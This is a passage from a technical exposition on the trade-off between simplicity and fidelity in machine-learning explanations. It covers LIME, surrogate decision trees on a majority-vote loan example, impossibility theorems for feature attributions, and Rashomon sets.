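Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the trade-off between an explanation's simplicity and its fidelity as an optimisation problem with a term for each.

### LIME's objective

For an input $x$, LIME's explanation is

$$g_x = \operatorname{argmin}_{g \in G} \; \big[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

where "argmin" means the $g$ that makes the sum smallest. The symbols stand for:

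- $f$: the target model, which outputs a number such as the probability of repayment.
- $g$: a candidate surrogate, from a family $G$ such as linear models or decision trees.
- $\pi_x$: the weight of each altered copy of $x$, larger for copies closer to $x$.
- $\mathcal{L}$: the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ on those copies, so a low value means high fidelity.
- $\Omega$: the complexity of $g$, such as a tree's depth or the number of non-zero weights.

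Ribeiro and colleagues used linear surrogates and measured mismatch by squared differences:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of 1s and 0s that records which of the original's words or image patches the copy keeps. $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If $\sigma$ is 1, a copy at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 gets 0.02.

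LIME's complexity term is zero if $g$ has at most $K$ non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so no gain in fidelity can justify using more than $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* gives a softer version, which multiplies the complexity term by a number $\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is the amount of mismatch an analyst will accept to reduce complexity by one unit.

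The formula leaves nearly every choice to the user, including the family $G$, the distance, the width $\sigma$, the limit $K$ and the features the explanation may mention. Some choices rule out a faithful explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain it, because the tone isn't in any particular patch.

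The width has no obviously right value either. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that a feature's weight can vanish at certain widths. It analysed the public LIME software for tabular data, which by default cuts each feature into four ranges and draws 5,000 altered copies. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that slightly changing the width could greatly change the weights on German credit data. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants researchers have proposed, which differ in their sampling, weighting or surrogates.

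### A majority vote, worked in full

Suppose the bank's model approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions. The input 110 represents an applicant who meets the first two conditions but not the third. The model approves four of the eight possible inputs: 011, 101, 110 and 111.

Let the surrogate be a decision tree that tests one condition at a time, and let its loss be the share of inputs on which its output differs from the original model's, plus $\lambda$ times its depth.

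| Depth | A best tree | Inputs matched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always approve | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Approve if the first condition holds | 6 of 8 | 0.25 + λ |
| 2 | Ask about two conditions | 6 of 8 | 0.25 + 2λ |
| 3 | Ask about two, then the third if they disagree | 8 of 8 | 3λ |

The one-question tree is wrong only on 100 and 011, where the first condition is outvoted by the other two. Adding a second question doesn't reduce the error. If the two answers agree, they settle the vote, but the one-question tree already got those inputs right. If they disagree, the third condition decides, and a tree that doesn't test it will be wrong on half of those inputs.

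The three-level tree has a lower objective value than the one-question tree when $3\lambda < 0.25 + \lambda$, which means $\lambda$ is below 0.125. The one-question tree has a lower value than the constant when $\lambda$ is below 0.25. So the best choice is the three-level tree for $\lambda$ below 0.125, the one-question tree from there to 0.25, and the constant above that. At $\lambda = 0.2$, for example, the values are 0.50 for the constant and 0.45, 0.65 and 0.60 for the trees with one, two and three levels. The two-level tree is never the best choice, because its second level adds $\lambda$ to the objective without making it more faithful than the one-question tree.

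Fidelity here rises in jumps, so an analyst who added one level at a time and stopped when fidelity stalled would stop at a tree with one question and miss the perfect tree. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plotted fidelity against the number of features on five datasets and found that adding features past a shallow peak could even reduce it. An extra level can't make the best possible tree less faithful, since the tree could leave that level unused, but a fitted surrogate can fit chance patterns in its training sample.

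Using a single $\lambda$ can also miss a good option. A majority vote of five conditions has 32 possible inputs, and the best trees of depth 0 to 5 match it on 16, 22, 22, 26, 26 and 32 of them. The three-level tree is more faithful than any shallower one, yet no value of $\lambda$ selects it. Below about 0.078 the five-level tree minimises the objective, and above that the one-question tree or the constant does. Someone who could follow three questions but not five would therefore never see the tree that suits them. Capping the depth, similar to LIME's $K$, would find it. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) instead searches for a curve of surrogates along which improving one measure always worsens the other.

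We can also fix the fidelity and minimise complexity. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) defines the "effective complexity" of an attribution as the smallest number of top features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance when the other features vary. For applicant 111 in the three-condition vote, the decision changes 25% of the time if we hold one condition fixed and draw the other two at random, and never if we hold two fixed. The effective complexity is therefore one feature at a tolerance of 0.3 and two at 0.1.

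### What a smaller scope costs

The trees above had to describe the model on every input, whereas LIME concentrates on inputs near one case. For applicant 111, we can count an input as near if it differs in at most one condition. The nearby inputs are then 111, 011, 101 and 110, and the model approves all four. The constant "approve" therefore matches the model on every nearby input without using any questions, although it matches on only half of all inputs. The applicant learns that she would still get the loan if she lost any one condition, but not that she would be refused if she lost two.

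A neighbourhood of the same size can be harder to describe. The model refuses two of applicant 110's neighbours, 010 and 100, and approves the third, 111. A constant matches the model on two of these four inputs, and one question matches it on three. Matching all four takes two questions, about the first and second conditions.

LIME's linear weights show the same effect. Suppose LIME uses all eight inputs as copies of 111, and each changed condition multiplies a copy's weight by $w$. The least-squares fit then gives every condition a score of $2w/(1+w)^2$. This score is 0.5 when all copies count equally ($w = 1$), 0.17 at $w = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $w = 0.01$. A narrow enough neighbourhood therefore makes all three conditions look irrelevant, even though the bank's rule is the same throughout.

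*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar collapse on real data. With a very small width, LIME returned zero for every feature when explaining a wine classifier. The paper traces this to the weighting, which put nearly all the weight on the wine being explained, so the altered copies hardly influenced the fit. In the majority vote, by contrast, the near-zero scores correctly describe a region where the output is flat.

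Two local explanations, "approve" near 111 and "refuse" near 000, can together cover the whole vote perfectly. Each is as simple as an explanation can be, and every input is near exactly one of the two. But to know which one applies, a reader has to check whether at least two conditions hold, which is the bank's rule. The complexity has moved from the explanation into the description of its region. It therefore helps to define a local explanation as a region paired with a simple classifier for that region, as *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) does.

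*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) expresses the drawback of narrow regions mathematically. It considers methods that fit all their local explanations to one finite sample of $m$ inputs, and bounds the error of those explanations on new inputs. One term in the bound is the error on the sample itself, which tends to rise as the neighbourhoods widen. Another is roughly the number of separate pieces in the overall description, which rises as the neighbourhoods narrow and overlap less. This number ranges from 1, when all the neighbourhoods coincide, to $\sqrt{m}$, when none overlap.

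### Eight methods, one problem

LIME is openly an approximation of a model near one input. Shapley values and saliency maps seem to be different kinds of thing, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods solve versions of one problem, which they call local function approximation:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

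Here $x_0$ is the input to explain and $\xi$ is a random change to it. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of these changes is the neighbourhood, $\ell$ is the mismatch after a change, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. In all eight methods, $G$ is the family of linear models and the explanation is the set of fitted weights. The objective has no separate complexity term, so the choice of $G$ alone determines simplicity.

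| Method | Change to the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switches features off, favouring copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP, a way to estimate SHAP values | Switches features off, with weights derived from Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Changes in output |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
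| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla gradients, the slopes behind saliency maps | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input down by a random factor | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Scales the whole input down very slightly | Slopes |

This explains the earlier disagreement over a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP are each right about the inputs they cover, but they cover different ones. Integrated gradients scales the whole input (1, 3) down through points such as (0.5, 1.5), where the first number is always smaller and so gets all the credit. SHAP sets the numbers to zero separately. Setting either one to zero makes the output zero, so they share the credit equally.

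The framework doesn't cover every method. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so its scores can't come from approximating the function alone. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the framework for the same eight methods.

Smoothing can introduce the trade-off without an explicit penalty. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats many gradient methods as replacing the model with an implicit surrogate, and defines an "explanation gap" between the model and the surrogate. Vanilla gradients have a gap of zero because they use the model itself.

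Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case mismatch that any member of $G$ can achieve over all inputs. Then for any explanation in $G$, however good it is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of $x_0$ where its worst mismatch is at least $d(f, G)$. The proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The worst mismatch there is the explanation's worst over all inputs, which by definition can't be smaller than $d(f, G)$.

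In the majority vote, let $G$ contain only the two constants and count each mismatch as 1. Each constant is wrong on some input, so $d(f, G) = 1$. The constant "approve" matches $f$ near 111 but not in a neighbourhood that includes 000. If $G$ includes three-level trees, $d(f, G) = 0$ and the theorem rules nothing out.

Han and colleagues conclude that no method can be best in every neighbourhood, but their theorem is weaker. It concerns only the worst point in a neighbourhood built to contain that point, which may represent an applicant who could never exist. It doesn't limit average error or guarantee that a rival explanation would do better in the same place. Stronger impossibility theorems need further assumptions about the model or the explanation.

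Their experiments support the broader conclusion more directly. They explained a neural network's predictions of national life expectancy at 100 test points, then changed the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. Which methods did best depended largely on the type of change. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best when random noise was added instead.

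Han and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by checking whether the explanation recovers the target model when that model is itself in $G$. For the linear model $2x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (4, 1), vanilla gradients pass because they return the true weights, 2 and 3. Integrated gradients fails because it returns each weight times its input, 8 and 3, which also reverses the ranking of the features. The check suits readers who want to know how the model responds to changes, but an applicant asking what drove her score may want the 8 and 3, since these are the two features' contributions to the output of 11.

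### When a shallow tree is enough

A tree with three levels matches the vote of three conditions perfectly. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies which targets have faithful shallow trees in general. The target can be any yes-or-no classifier, such as a neural network. Each split in the tree must use a question from a fixed set $H$, such as "is the balance at least $t$?" for any $t$. Mismatch is the probability that the tree and the target disagree on an input drawn from some distribution.

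The main theorem requires $H$ to have finite "VC dimension", meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs its questions can separate in every possible way. Threshold questions about a fixed number of features meet this requirement. For each target, exactly one of three cases then holds:

- The target is not approximable. Under some distribution, no tree gets below a certain mismatch.
- The target is approximable but not interpretable. Trees can get as close as anyone likes, but no formula based on the permitted mismatch limits their depth for every distribution.
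- The target is uniformly interpretable. A single depth $\kappa$ is enough for every distribution and every permitted mismatch above zero.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a target that is "yes" inside a disk and "no" outside it. If the questions can only cut the plane with vertical lines, no tree can separate a point inside the disk from a point directly above it that lies outside. With straight cuts at any angle, trees can approximate the disk, but they need more and more cuts as the data concentrate near its edge. If no data fall in a gap around the disk, a polygon can enclose the disk with its edges inside the gap, so a fixed number of cuts classifies every point correctly.

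For such an $H$, the theorem shows that either no formula limits the depth, or the depth stops growing at $\kappa$ as the permitted mismatch shrinks. This rules out the steady trade-off one might expect, in which some targets need one more level each time the permitted mismatch halves. If the VC dimension is infinite, depth grows at most logarithmically for interpretable targets, and it is not known whether a constant depth would be enough. Similar results hold for other measures of complexity, such as the size of a logical circuit.

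The proof combines shallow, mediocre trees into a deep, accurate one. In the majority vote example, there are three one-question trees, one for each condition. On any input at most one of them is wrong, so under any distribution at least one has a mismatch of a third or less, which is better than a coin toss. The combined tree has a copy of the second tree at each leaf of the first, and a copy of the third at each leaf of those copies. Each final leaf gives the majority of the three answers along its path, so this three-level tree is always right. Bressan and colleagues show that whenever trees of some fixed depth beat a coin toss by a fixed margin under every distribution, a limited number of them can be combined in this way.

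A constant limit on depth can still allow enormous trees, because the constant itself can be large. Suppose a bank's model uses 50 yes-or-no features. A tree that asks about all 50 matches it exactly, so the model is uniformly interpretable with $\kappa$ no greater than 50, whatever the model does. But that tree can have $2^{50}$ leaves, about a quadrillion. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) calls a model interpretable if every decision has an explanation that a person can understand, and trees meet this standard only when their depth is small. Even a ten-level tree can contain 1,024 separate reasons, each with up to ten conditions. The trade-off also still applies in full at depths below $\kappa$. In the three-condition vote, a reader who can follow only one question must accept a 25% mismatch if all inputs are equally likely.

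The theorem also allows a different tree for each permitted mismatch and each distribution of inputs. Suppose the target separates 0 from the positive integers, and each question asks whether a number lies between 1 and some chosen $n$. If half the inputs are 0 and larger numbers are increasingly rare, one question is enough for any permitted mismatch above zero. But $n$ has to grow as the permitted mismatch shrinks, so no single tree works for every level. Similarly, a bank whose mix of applicants changes might need a different tree of the same depth.

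Bressan and colleagues prove that shallow trees exist but don't address how to find them. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) builds on a 2023 proof by Koch, Strassle and Tan that learning a decision tree is NP-hard, even for an algorithm that can query the target on any input. NP-hard means no known algorithm is fast in every case, but exact solvers can still find optimal trees for some problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that these solvers can also build surrogates if an analyst replaces the true outcomes in the data with the target model's outputs. The resulting tree is optimal for the inputs in that dataset. A guarantee for all inputs requires the tree and the model to agree everywhere, which is a harder condition to meet.

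## Proofs of what explanations cannot do

Bressan and colleagues studied when a shallow decision tree can imitate a model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations of any form, including ordinary prose. They prove that four conditions can't all hold:

- The AI system works in a complex environment, where no short program produces the right outputs.
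- It performs well.
- People can understand its explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

### The inequality behind the four conditions

Suppose a model assigns probability $Q(y \mid x)$ to the right output $y$ given the input $x$. Its perplexity on that case is $1/Q(y \mid x)$, so lower perplexity means better performance. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits.

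The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A typical record of a million coin flips has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can print it. The conditional version, $C(y \mid x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x$.

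An explanation $e$ counts as completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision. With $|e|$ as its length in bits, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\,|e_X| + 2\log_2(|e_X|+1)\,\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and their correct outputs, and $e_X$ explains the model's behaviour on the single input $X$. The constant $c$ depends on the interpreter and the programming language but not on the model. Ignoring the logarithmic term and the constant, log perplexity plus explanation length must be at least the complexity of the correct output.

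The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. Given the input and a faithful explanation, a computer can work out the probability of every output. A standard code, which gives shorter codewords to likelier outputs, can then identify the right output in about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. Together, the explanation and the codeword are enough to print $y$ from $x$, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. The logarithmic term counts the bits that mark where the explanation ends. If the right output has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 100 bits, the explanation needs at least about 880 bits, ignoring the constant.

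Length stands in for interpretability because researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of an understandable explanation. A short explanation can still be baffling, but nobody can understand one that is too long to read, so ruling out short explanations rules out understandable ones. A model's code and weights, for example, explain it with complete fidelity but can be too long to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take about four years. Some long texts are easy to follow because they are repetitive, but those have short equivalents, which the theorem also covers.

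### When the inequality has force

A complex environment can still allow a short, faithful explanation if its complexity is pure chance. Suppose a model must predict 1,000 fair coin flips. The results have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best model has a log perplexity of 1,000 bits. The inequality then allows a very short explanation, "every flip is fair", which is completely faithful. If the right output is instead always the same patternless 1,000-bit password, a good model must contain the password, and so must any faithful explanation of the model.

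Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the average complexity of a real task such as conversation. They hypothesize that no short program will do such tasks well. Their reason is that text generators performed poorly until large language models arrived.

The inequality is also weak when outputs are short. A program can always print $y$ by containing a copy of it, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much more than the length of $y$. Because the bank's model outputs one bit, "approve" or "refuse", the inequality sets no useful minimum length for an explanation of one decision. It can set a useful minimum for an explanation of the whole model, because the same proof works if we treat a million applicants as one long input and their outcomes as one long output.

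The constant can also hide a lot. If the interpreter already contained the bank's model, the words "use the bank's model" would be a completely faithful explanation. The inequality would still hold, but only with a huge negative $c$. Human readers also bring knowledge to an explanation, and the theorem doesn't measure how much.

An earlier theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than a given model must contain some error. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an error-free explanation is itself a description of the model and can't be shorter than the shortest one. A network with a billion weights can still have a short, perfect explanation if it only computes whether a balance exceeds $10,000. Suzuki and Wang add a reason to expect that good models of complex tasks won't have such short, perfect explanations.

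### How much fidelity a short explanation can keep

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up on complete faithfulness in most applications and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter. They advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be partly unfaithful. They make an exception where people can accept replacing the original model with a simpler one that performs somewhat worse.

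The theorem supports giving up complete faithfulness where its conditions hold, but it doesn't show how much faithfulness must be lost. An explanation that gets every probability right to three decimal places and one that is wrong half the time both fall short of complete faithfulness by this definition.

Suppose there are a billion possible applicants, and the bank's model follows a two-question tree for all but a million of them. If the exceptions have no pattern, identifying them takes about 11 million bits, as much text as several novels. No short explanation is therefore completely faithful, but the tree still matches 99.9% of decisions. The theorem does not distinguish this model from one whose decisions have no pattern at all, where a page of text could match barely more than half of them.

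Suzuki and Wang's own appendix gives an example in which a nearly perfect description is much shorter than a perfect one. They take a simple list of output probabilities and move a small amount of probability to one extremely complex output. An exact description of the new list has to identify that output, so it can be arbitrarily long, but a short description of the old list is still almost exactly right. They use this example to compare an environment with a model, but it applies equally well to a model and its explanation.

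A regulator could therefore still require 99% agreement on a stated set of applicants, and a bank could not use the theorem to argue that this is impossible. The theorem also doesn't show which parts of a system's behaviour a short explanation can describe well. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work.

### One explanation for every version of an input

*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that switch features off, such as LIME and SHAP. In its example, a diabetic patient has three positive test results, A, B and C. An AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 of those units to A, B and C. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without C and expects 2 units. The system recommends 3, and now attributes 1.5 each to A and B.

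For a fixed input with $n$ features, there are $2^n$ versions with some features switched off. Let $f$ be the target model's output on these versions and $G$ the set of functions that people can understand. Zhang and colleagues define three properties:

- **Interpretable:** the explanation $g$ belongs to $G$.
- **Consistent:** the method returns the same $g$ for every version.
- **Efficient:** $g(x) = f(x)$ for the version $x$ that it explains.

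If $f$ is not in $G$, no method can have all three properties. A consistent method returns a single $g$. If that $g$ is efficient on every version, it equals $f$ everywhere, so $f$ would have to be in $G$.

The three-condition majority vote shows the conflict. Count "approve" as 1 and "refuse" as 0, and let $G$ contain only linear functions. Using an applicant who meets no conditions as the baseline, SHAP gives each condition 1/3 for applicant 111 and gives the first two conditions 1/2 each for applicant 110. Both sets of scores correctly add up to 1, but they are different explanations. The best single linear function starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each condition met, and it is wrong by 0.25 on all eight inputs.

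The proof doesn't depend on the methods removing features, so it applies to any explanation from a class that doesn't contain the model. If $G$ includes three-level trees, the majority vote is in $G$ and the conflict disappears. The proof also doesn't limit the size of the error, but a second theorem gives a lower bound on error and disagreement combined. If a method uses different explanations for different regions, their total error plus their total disagreement with the average explanation is at least the error of the best single explanation, which is 0.25 for linear explanations of the vote.

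Zhang and colleagues propose keeping consistency but relaxing efficiency to "truthfulness". A truthful explanation captures everything about the model that a chosen set of terms, such as single features and pairs of features, can express, and omits the rest. The linear function above is truthful for single conditions, and its error of 0.25 comes from an interaction among all three conditions.

In tests on ImageNet photographs, one version of the method had up to 31.8 times less error than integrated gradients. But that version used nine separate explanations, and the method can also include interactions between image patches. With 16 patches, integrated gradients gives 16 scores, while there are 120 possible pairs and 560 possible triples. Some of the extra fidelity may therefore come from longer explanations.

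### Attributions that do no better than guessing

People often read a feature attribution as advice. The refused applicant, whose balance scored −0.20, will probably assume that saving a little more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be worthless for any method that is both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

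Suppose two banks use only the balance, and the baseline is an applicant with $10,000. Their models draw straight lines between these scores:

| Balance | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Bank B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For an applicant with $4,000, completeness forces both attributions to be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Yet saving another $1,000 would raise her score to 0.45 at Bank A and lower it to 0.35 at Bank B. An attribution can also change when the model stays the same near her balance. If Bank A changed only its score at $10,000, from 0.60 to 0.20, her attribution there would become +0.20. Adding inputs that the models ignore doesn't avoid the problem, because linearity still gives the balance the same attribution.

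The general theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in that region with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Common neural networks meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the family has both.

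Now take any test that uses only the attributions to decide whether a model's output is rising or falling. Let $s_1$ be its success rate on the rising model it handles worst, and $s_2$ its success rate on the falling model it handles worst. The theorem is

$$s_1 + s_2 \leq 1$$

A coin toss achieves 1. This failure occurs right next to the input, whereas the failure in the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues occurs in a neighbourhood enlarged to include it.

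The result concerns the worst models in a family, and training might rarely produce a model like Bank B's, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

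The value −0.20 correctly gives the difference between this applicant and the baseline applicant. It is unreliable only as a guide to how the model's output would respond if this applicant's data changed, and for linear models it can be used for that too. A gradient gives the response to small enough changes and would distinguish the two banks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. Bank A or B can run its model once with a balance of $5,000 to find out whether $1,000 more would help. A user can test whether a feature matters within some range by trying random values in that range and checking whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. If the model's slope has a known limit, the user can calculate how many tries are enough. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations detect a sensitive model over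 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Their formula gives five evaluations for one feature under the same conditions. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and an applicant without access to the model can't run the test herself.

### Rankings of correlated features

A bank may also want to publish one ranking of the features its model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on such rankings when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the bank's model relies more on income, retraining it with a different random seed may produce a model that predicts equally well but relies more on the ratio.

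Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce. It is complete, in a different sense from the one above, if it ranks every pair of features. The only assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that some models rank two collinear features one way and others rank them the opposite way.

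The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for every model. But some model relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but whether a bank's models have the Rashomon property depends on its data and training. This distinction matters more for the numerical results. One Lean-checked formula, based on idealised premises about how much each split captures, predicts that gradient-boosted trees will use the dominant feature 5.3 times as often as its twin at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, the ratio was about 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees with three levels.

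The problem appears to be common, since they surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. It doesn't arise if training always produces the same model, or if the training algorithm has a built-in preference between the features. They recommend averaging importance over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which gives up completeness.

The average describes which features models trained on this data tend to use. A refused applicant needs to know which features the model applied to her case used, and a ranking faithful to that one model still exists.

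### Which theorems concern simplicity

One way to sort these results is to ask whether a longer explanation would solve the problem.

| Theorem | Source of the conflict | Would a longer explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Wang | The right outputs are complex | Yes, since the full weights are completely faithful |
| *The Limits of AI Explainability* | The explanation is simpler than the model | Yes, once it is as complex as the model |
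| Zhang and colleagues | The model is outside the permitted class | Yes, if the larger class contains the model |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | Scores depend on a distant baseline | No, even a score for every feature fails |
| Caraker and colleagues | Retrained models differ | No, since one account can't fit models that disagree |

The first three rows concern the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to one family of attribution methods. The remedy is to use a different method, which may give an even simpler answer, such as "$1,000 more would lower your score". The collinearity theorem applies to any complete ranking of features, so it can be avoided by allowing ties or by ranking the features of one model at a time.

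*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) proves limits that depend on how simple the target model is. The paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could be the true one. Gradients and counterfactuals aren't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP isn't informative if the model could be any decision tree. These methods can become informative when the user already knows enough about the model to rule out the more complicated possibilities.

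## Whether an accurate simple model removes the trade-off

The limits on short, faithful explanations apply when the target model is complicated. Rudin argues that people should use a model simple enough to read for high-stakes decisions. Such a model is its own explanation, so nobody needs a surrogate. Suzuki and Wang allowed for this option but expected the simpler model to perform somewhat worse, and the dispute is about how often that happens.

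Rudin thinks surrogates are a poor substitute for interpretable models. A surrogate that agrees with the bank's model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. If a readable surrogate agreed every time, the bank could use it instead of the original model.

The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

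- aged 18 to 20 and male
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. But COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if published, so the comparison is weaker evidence about complex machine-learning models.

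CORELS minimises almost the same objective as the surrogate trees described earlier, with the number of rules in place of depth. But it fits its rules to the actual outcomes rather than to a target model's outputs. Outcomes such as repayment are partly random, and the theory behind Rudin's position depends on that randomness.

### Many good models

For many datasets, very different models predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Caraker and colleagues treated it as an obstacle to ranking features. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, treat it as a reason to expect that one of the good models is simple. They define the Rashomon set of a class of models $F$ as

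$$\{f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \leq \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is an allowance. If the best model is wrong on 27% of cases and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 28%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

Their main theorem about simple models assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance $\delta$ of it, and that the loss is smooth, so a small change to a model can't change its error much. For example, if 20 good complex models are all more than $2\delta$ from one another, no two can share a simple neighbour within $\delta$, so there are at least 20 simple neighbours. If the error changes by at most $K$ times the distance between models, each simple neighbour's error is at most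 $K\delta$ higher than that of its complex model.

The first condition is enough to ensure that an accurate simple model exists, however small the Rashomon set is. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then the best one does too. A larger Rashomon set only increases the number of accurate simple models.

The size of the set of good models matters more when some of them have no simple model nearby. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this by drawing the simple class at random from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random draw of 526 will include a good one about 99.5% of the time. If only 0.1% are good, it takes about ten times as many draws to have the same chance. They call the example artificial, since simple models aren't chosen at random, and concede that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest an indirect check instead.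 If several unrelated algorithms reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the set of good models is probably large and a simple one is worth searching for.

### Why noise favours simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why Rashomon sets are often large. Noise here means chance in the outcomes, as when two applicants have identical records but only one repays.

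Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. Its error rises to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. In samples of 1,000 cases, its measured error typically differs from its true error by about 1.4 percentage points, up from 0.9. A flexible class of models is then more likely to contain one that fits the training data by luck and does worse on new cases.

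Analysts notice this gap when they test models on data held back from training, and they respond by choosing a simpler class of models. When researchers simulated this process on four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as they added noise. Finally, a simpler class contains a larger share of good models, which the researchers measured on 19 datasets using trees of increasing depth and linear models with increasing numbers of features. The analyst therefore ends up with a class rich in good models, some of which may have even simpler neighbours.

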